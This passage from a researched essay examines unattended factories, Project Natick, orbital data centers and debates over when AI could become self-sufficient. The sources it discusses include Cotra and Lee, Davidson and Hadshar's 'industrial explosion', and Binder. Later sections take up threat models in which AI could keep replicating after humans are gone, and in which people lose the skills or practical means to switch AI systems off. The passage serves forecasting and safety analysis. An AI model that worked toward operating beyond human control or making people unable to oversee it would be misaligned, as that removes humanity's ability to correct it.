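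Meanwhile, Meta is paying to train more people. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) describes a free program for fiber technicians, welders, plumbers and electricians that promises graduates a job. Many graduates will build new data centers rather than repair existing ones. If the robots work, Meta could add data centers faster than it adds maintenance staff and still employ more technicians in total.

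### Project Natick

Microsoft had earlier tested running servers without repairs. In 2018, for a research project called Natick, it sank a sealed vessel containing 855 servers off the coast of Scotland and ran another 135 in an ordinary data center for comparison. The trade publication DCD reports that the underwater servers ran unattended for 25 months and eight days, about 25 times as long as the 720-hour run claimed for Fanuc's machining cells.

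Six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives the underwater failure rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. Because there were so few failures, the true ratio is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the land rate divided by the underwater rate runs from about 3 to 24, so the underwater servers were almost certainly more reliable, but the difference may not be eightfold.

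Microsoft suspected several causes of equipment failure on land: corrosion from oxygen and humidity, temperature changes, and people bumping into machines when they replace broken parts (Fortune, 2020). The sealed vessel removed all these hazards at once, so the trial could not measure how much the absence of people helped. If technicians cause a noticeable share of failures, a sealed room on land that nobody enters should provide some of the same benefit.

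Hardware failures don't seem to have ended Project Natick. Ben Cutler, who led it, said in 2020 that it lost far fewer servers than an underwater data center could lose and still match one on land. By 2024, Microsoft had no underwater data centers. Noelle Walsh, the head of its data-center division, told DCD that the trial had worked but that she was not building subsea data centers "anywhere in the world". Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* notes that the company gave few details of its reasons. In ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, outside experts said the idea had never been practical for businesses. One likely drawback is that Microsoft would have had to raise the vessel to upgrade a single server.

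Natick's result may not carry over to AI hardware. Its underwater servers failed at about 0.03% a month and its land servers at about 0.2%. If IBM's figures refer to servers, even its lowest, 2% a month, is more than eight times the rate for Natick's land servers. A sealed vessel cannot prevent failures caused by GPUs and their memory running hot.

### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX, Google and the American company Starcloud all have plans for computing in orbit, where solar power is nearly constant. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that nobody can normally repair the hardware after launch, so most of these systems would have to fail in place, at least at first.

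Google's Project Suncatcher would link satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) says the simplest way to deal with failures is redundant provisioning, which means launching more chips than the job needs. The paper leaves repair in orbit for later research. According to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), the proposed formation has 81 satellites, and Google tested its chips against the radiation they would receive over five years.

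Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates how much work robots would do to maintain a 1-megawatt data center with 200 removable computing modules. All the rates are design assumptions, since nobody has run such a plant. About 70 parts would fail each year, including 24 computing modules. Robots would also make 323 to 349 planned replacements a year, because parts age and newer chips do more work for the same power. Leaving failed parts in place would avoid the roughly 70 repairs, but the aging hardware would still need replacing.

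Even very reliable robots would leave some work undone. At about 400 operations a year for each megawatt, a robot system that completed 99% of them would leave four per megawatt unfinished, or 4,000 a year in a 1-gigawatt data center. Turyshev therefore wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help. Showing that a robot meets this standard would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

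The unfinished jobs would be the difficult ones, such as fixing a stuck connector, a bent latch or a leak that nobody can locate. In Turyshev's scheme, operators on the ground would guide robots by remote control, a visiting spacecraft would bring heavier tools, and astronauts would come only if those methods failed. A permanent crew might make economic sense at a capacity somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. At 1 gigawatt, the crew would have about 20 to 25 technicians. The repair robots would also need repairs, because about one major robot unit in ten would fail each year.

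### Spare capacity

A data center that leaves failed units unrepaired must start with enough spare capacity to last until it is replaced. If units fail at a constant annual rate λ, the share still working after *T* years is e^(−λ*T*), so the operator must install e^(λ*T*) times the capacity it wants at the end. The following results are for four years, the lifetime Turyshev assumes for computing modules.

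| Assumed failure rate | Failures per year | Still working after four years | Extra capacity needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, underwater | 0.33% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Natick, on land | 2.9% | 89% | 12% |
| Turyshev's computing modules | 12% | 62% | 62% |

At Natick's underwater failure rate, repair would hardly be worthwhile. But at 12% a year, the operator would have to buy, launch and power 62% more modules than it needed at the end. The extra modules would be in use at first, but their number would shrink every month, so customers who needed constant capacity could not rely on them.

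If failed servers are repaired, a data center only needs enough spares to cover those awaiting repair. Suppose a cluster of 12,500 servers needs 48 repairs a day, each on a different server, and each takes three days. At any time, 144 servers are out of use, or 1.2% of the total. If robots cut the wait to an hour, only two are out of use. Robots would therefore reduce the number of spares needed by about 1% of the cluster, which is worthwhile when servers are expensive. But repair by technicians already achieves most of the reduction compared with leaving failed servers unrepaired.

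Robots can't shorten the wait for parts from elsewhere. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where automatic fault detection and recovery raised availability from 86.3% to 98.3% over several months. Repair time still depended mainly on the outside company servicing the accelerators, and users held back some capacity in case of sudden failures. In orbit, where new parts might take six months to arrive, Turyshev allows for a reserve of 5% to 10% in large systems even with robots on site.

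### Replacing a whole generation

A new generation of AI chips can bring different racks, connectors and cooling, as well as denser cables, so a robot that works well on one system may be of little use on the next. Microsoft's robot could replace the connectors on a GB200 switch in a demonstration, but Meta does not consider its robots ready for the cabling of the GB300. A data center has fewer changeovers than a phone factory, but each one involves thousands of connections, most of which people still make.

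Leaving failed equipment in place simplifies replacement. The operator raises the vessel or retires the satellite and installs a complete new one, so nobody has to work around old cables. But working equipment is discarded along with the failed parts. Turyshev estimates that replacing complete orbital units every four years would take 12.5 tonnes of hardware a year for each megawatt. Replacing only the computing modules would take 1.25 tonnes, because the solar panels, radiators and frame could stay. Turyshev considers replacing complete units suitable for early demonstrations but too heavy for anything beyond a few megawatts.

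Going without repair moves the skilled work to the factory that makes the replacements. If Google kept 81 data center satellites in service and each lasted five years, it would need about 16 new ones a year, and workers on the ground would have to assemble, test and launch them.

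## Forecasts of production that needs no people

Every plant that runs unattended today still depends on people somewhere, if only at the companies that make its spare parts. A forecast of production without people therefore has to cover the whole supply chain. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, sets a demanding standard. AI would count as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AI systems and their chips, power plants, factories and robots could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

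Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Machines would handle operation, repair, changeovers and engineering at every plant in the chain, including the ones that made the repair robots.

Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends on what people have installed as well as what AI can do. If AI could run every power plant but people still maintained them by hand, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra doesn't expect the gap between what AI can do and what is installed to last more than a couple of years, because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate once they can.

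In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance by the end of 2026 at 2.5%. For that to happen so soon, AI would probably have had to become far better than the best human experts and then work out how to run industry with about 10,000 humanoid robots or other existing machines.

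An earlier estimate was much longer. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need, including self-diagnosis, self-repair and a supply of spare parts, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the current level of technology. But this estimate is weak evidence, because Yamakawa had language models of the time rate the difficulty of each technology.

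### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later proposed rating how far a sector can do without people by how much its output would fall if nobody could work in it any more. She puts the loss at 100% in every major sector today. Without farmers, for example, tractors and harvesters would stand still.

| Milestone | What happens if people stop working in the sector |
|---|---|
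| Adequacy | Output falls steeply, but machines alone still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would without the AI |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects research to pass the milestones first. The resulting AI could then learn skills such as mining and chipmaking from far less data than today's systems need, so reaching the production milestones would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. That could still be slow, because today's fab tools and their spare parts are designed for human hands.

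An unattended factory's score on this scale depends heavily on how long the test lasts. A good machining cell loses almost no output if everyone goes home for one night. If they stay away for a year, the cell runs out of castings and cutting tools and loses nearly all of the year's output.

Adequacy is also a slightly weaker standard than self-sufficiency, because machines could make some chips and still lose more than they made. If 12% of computing modules failed each year, the rate Turyshev assumed for data centers in orbit, the machines would have to replace that many annually to keep the stock from shrinking.

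### Cotra and Lee on how long AI will need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

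Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, existing robots would become much more useful as soon as the software improved. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train them on. The usual reply is that other sensors can compensate, as lidar does in cars.

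Lee's point about repair is stronger. He argues that a robot is not worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Whether robots can be self-sufficient depends on how much work the repair takes. A robot that runs nonstop for a week provides 168 hours of labor. If repairing it takes 20 hours of robot labor, including making the parts, the robots spend 12% of their time on their own upkeep. If it takes 168 hours, they can do nothing else. Frequent breakdowns are tolerable if robots can fix one another quickly, but none of the humanoids in Chinese car plants is reported to maintain other machines.

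Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years ago but are still not everywhere.

Production could grow faster than that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. About 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, which fits that pace, but Denain and Rivière warn that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

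They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become useful. By the end of 2030, they think an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Precision reducers are the tightest limit, since the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If output kept doubling every year after 2030, the total would pass 100 million between late 2033 and mid-2036, six to nine years after the surge. That is somewhat faster than Lee expects, but it leaves his doubts about durability unresolved. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would also still need 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

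Lee argues that machines may do 99% of a job in the supply chain, but someone has to be there for the rest. If AI needs a mineral from Chile, for example, there must be a person at that mine. He thinks the number of people needed across the whole chain would far exceed the few thousand that Cotra considers possible. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. Collier asked who would bother to automate the making of obscure components far up the chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots, none of which are at work yet, could take on many small jobs without a separate engineering project for each.

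The other dispute is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by experiment. SK hynix's software already draws on its engineers' judgment, which supports her first point. The second is less certain, because experiments in a fab use up costly wafers and machine time.

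Lee also doubts that fabs would gain much from replacing their remaining staff, since most of the routine work is probably automated already. Collier and Cotra think the gain would come from building more fabs. The chipmaker TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips, and trained workers are scarce outside Taiwan. Collier and Cotra's argument is stronger, because a shortage of technicians can delay a new fab even if its wage bill is small.

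The industry's expectations are hard to reconcile with Cotra's date. On average, respondents to the SEMI survey expected fab maintenance to be automated in late 2033. That would leave little more than two years to automate everything else by Cotra's date, unless mines, power plants and toolmakers were automated at the same time as fabs, as Cotra expects.

Cotra also thinks AI might skip robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines, possibly based on biology. Lee accepts that a very capable AI might do this but thinks it could take decades. Lights-out factories offer no evidence either way.

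### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought ask how fast industry would grow once robots could build more robots. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace those workers, and networks of factories can make all their own machines. Finally, much smaller machines build things on an atomic scale.

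In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast, workers wear cameras and microphones and follow instructions from AI. They estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run companies would produce three times as much. The number of manual workers could also double as people left office jobs. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. This may count some gains twice, since the best companies are probably more productive partly because they employ better workers.

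For the second stage, they estimate how long the world's robots and other machines would take to double in number. The most recent doubling of the number of robots took six years. Their first method compares the capital in factories with what the factories add in value each year:

doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, it takes about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this estimate to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI to run the factories much better than people do.

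The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar call the work rough, and their conclusions vary from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

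The first method does not account for the many things factories make besides machines, or for the capital in the mines and power plants they depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes both by using government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and makes too few machine tools.

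Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If costs fall as they have in the wider economy, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every three doublings in the number of robots. Starting at one year per doubling, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would fit unlimited doublings into six years, so a physical limit must end it at some point. They use animals as a guide to that limit, noting that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week.

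All these doubling times are estimates of how fast growth would be once robots can do every physical job, including repairing the factories. They are not evidence that robots will be able to do this soon.

Binder considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but less well if it is rebuilding an etch chamber. Suppose 5 workers in 100 do the task now and only 15 of the other 95 can learn it. Production could then grow only fourfold. AI instructions might let many more people learn, which would bring the limit closer to Binder's figure.

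### The argument from precedent

People could cite lights-out factories in support of either Cotra's forecast or Lee's. The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Some plants already produce for a night, a weekend or longer with nobody on the floor.
2. Better machines have steadily lengthened these runs and reduced the number of people.
3. The work that people still do is of the same kind as the work machines have taken over.
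4. Full autonomy is therefore a matter of extending what already works.

The first premise is true, and the second is partly true. Fanuc ran machines unattended overnight in 1980, and in 2002 it had cells designed to run unattended for 720 hours. If unattended runs had kept lengthening at that rate, they would have reached ten years by about 2025, but 720 hours is still the figure people quote.

The third premise is weaker than the others because machines took over repeated movements of rigid parts, whereas maintenance involves finding unfamiliar faults and handling dirty, flexible or worn objects. Machines now do some of that work, though. Fanuc's cells retry after a failed reading, and its cabinet plant cleans its dies automatically.

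The pessimistic argument starts from the same plants:

1. Factories have run unattended for more than 40 years.
2. All the well-documented ones still rely on people for repair and redesign.
3. Their owners had good reason to remove those people and could not.
4. Production without people is therefore still far off.

The third premise is doubtful here too, because forty years of relying on maintainers doesn't show that companies spent those years trying and failing to replace them. Companies mostly tried to replace assemblers, who were numerous, and had less to gain from replacing a few technicians. Lam introduced its maintenance robot only in 2024, and SEMI published its plan for automating fab maintenance in 2026.

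The conclusion also assumes that whatever held back earlier machines will hold back the next ones, but that depends on what the obstacle was.

### Intelligence, dexterity or cost

Binder argues that a lack of intelligence has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do a skilled job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly names control and cost as the main barriers to dexterous robots. Its example is a surgical robot that, under human control, can peel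 a quail egg without breaking the membrane inside.

This suggests testing maintenance robots by having a skilled technician operate them and seeing which repairs are still impossible. Lam's Dextro comes close to such a test. A technician supplies the intelligence, yet at launch it did only selected tasks. Either the hardware could not do the others or Lam had not found it worthwhile to design attachments for them.

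| Obstacle | Examples | What better AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Tracing a fault; reprogramming robots for a new car model | Most of it |
| Dexterity | Dense data-center cables; wiring harnesses; seals in an etch chamber | Control of the hand, but not its sensors, size or wear |
| Cost | Automating assembly of 150 wire-cutting machines a month | The price of engineering, and less directly the price of robots |

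AI should help most with the first obstacle and already helps with diagnosis, but the Augsburg figures suggest that most of the job would remain even if diagnosis were perfect.

Better control can make up for a crude hand. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch, and Denain and Rivière report that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers. But if a gripper doesn't fit between two cables, better control won't help, and the equipment has to change. Lee accepts that changing the equipment could work, since cheap robots with poor hands could do a great deal if machines had bigger knobs. Fanuc's cabinet plant shows how slow such redesign can be, though AI engineers might speed it up.

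Cost may be the obstacle that changes most. Much of the expense of automating a rare job is engineering time, so a robot that needed no programming would make many more jobs worth automating. Lee still expects companies to prefer a fixed robot with a person to carry parts and repair it, because the pair costs less than a humanoid that does everything. His prediction matches what most plants in China have done so far. It would be wrong if humanoids became so cheap and reliable that employing the person cost more.

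### People who are needed but could not take over

Before AI becomes self-sufficient, there could be a long period when production still needs people but few of them understand it. Cotra expects a time when AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and nobody is sure how easily the remaining workers could be replaced. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would also fit this description, because people would do the physical work while AI supplied the knowledge. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse.

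Technicians' skills can fade even if a plant dismisses nobody. Suppose a plant has five technicians and its robots need 50 difficult repairs a year, so each technician does ten. If the robots become ten times as reliable, each technician does only one. The plant could keep a single technician, who would do all five, but then nobody could do the repairs when that person was ill or had retired. Relying on a vendor's service center would solve that problem but give the plant's own staff even less practice.

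Several recent papers extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills to take over. According to *AI Debris* (2026), removing a failed system doesn't bring back the staff and tacit knowledge it displaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that still have the legal right and physical access to switch a system off but have no workable way to operate without it.

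*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes the most pessimistic case. In its mathematical model, human skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability, then returns orders of magnitude more slowly than it disappeared. Researchers have not yet tested either prediction. The DMG Mori plant in Russia recovered within months, but most of its former staff had returned. A factory whose last experts had retired decades earlier would match the model much more closely.

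*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research on airline pilots, who kept their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. If technicians are similar, they would still be able to change a gearbox long after losing the ability to work out which one was faulty. AI is also taking over diagnosis before repair, so technicians would get less practice at the skill that fades faster.

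Nobody has shown that the loss of human skill is inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself argues that independent backup systems, retained experts and rehearsed transitions can prevent it, and *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular "fire drills". Companies may also protect skills out of self-interest. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) studies a firm that can give up some current output to keep workers involved, so that they can step in when the AI fails. But other employers value the same skills, so the firm may give up that output and then lose the worker.

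A firm would also consider only its own losses. It might reasonably rely on a vendor's specialists for ordinary faults, even if that left many firms exposed to an event like the Enercon outage. *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore treats this as a problem for society as a whole. It argues for preserving selected technical skills, and warns that AI may also develop abilities that no human expert has had. People could not preserve those through practice alone, because they would first have to learn them from the AI.
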